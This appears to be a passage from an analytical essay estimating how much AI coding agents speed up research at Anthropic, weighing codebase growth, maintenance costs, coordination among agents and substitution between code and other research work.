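The measured pace of about 2 is, if anything, higher than the predicted 1.5, but coordination may still have slowed the work. AI may have helped with tasks other than coding, experiment compute may have grown faster, and some of the acceleration had other causes. Any of these could have offset that slowdown. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 also includes values below the prediction.

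### Why the evidence does not extend to hundredfold growth

Anthropic's recent experience is a weak test of mild diseconomies of scale. If the number of contributors had stayed constant and little of the new code had replaced old code, nine months of merging at the recent rates would have roughly doubled the codebase. In COCOMO II, doubling a program raises the effort per line by 7% with the middle ratings and 17% with the worst. Nobody could detect a change that small in a company whose tools were improving so quickly. The experience is evidence against a steep penalty at the present size, but we can't tell from it whether the penalty would stay mild or become steep as the codebase grows.

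The added maintenance work may also come later than the benefits. Most of the additional code is less than a year old, and developers have not yet had to adapt it to many new uses. In the projects that adopted Cursor, the extra complexity outlasted the gain in output. Anthropic's models may clean up old code better than those tools did, but one year of faster progress is not enough to tell whether they will keep up with the maintenance.

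Anthropic's organisation has also changed less than its output. People there still choose most of the problems and divide up the work, and each of them directs multiple agents. In a fully automated company, agents would have to assign and direct one another's work, perhaps among millions of copies. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. That would slow progress before full automation, whether or not large teams of agents coordinate well.

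Counts of code will also become less informative about research progress as they grow. At an eightfold increase, Kwa's estimate of uplift hardly depends on how easily code replaces other research work (σ). At a hundredfold increase, it ranges from 3.8 at σ = 0.5 to 26 at σ = 2. In Greenblatt's formula, with experiment compute on its old trend, those values would make overall progress between 1.7 and 4.3 times as fast as before AI. If Anthropic produced a hundred times as much code but progressed only 1.7 times as fast, the cause could be coordination costs, or its agents could be coordinating perfectly while code is a poor substitute for the rest of the research.
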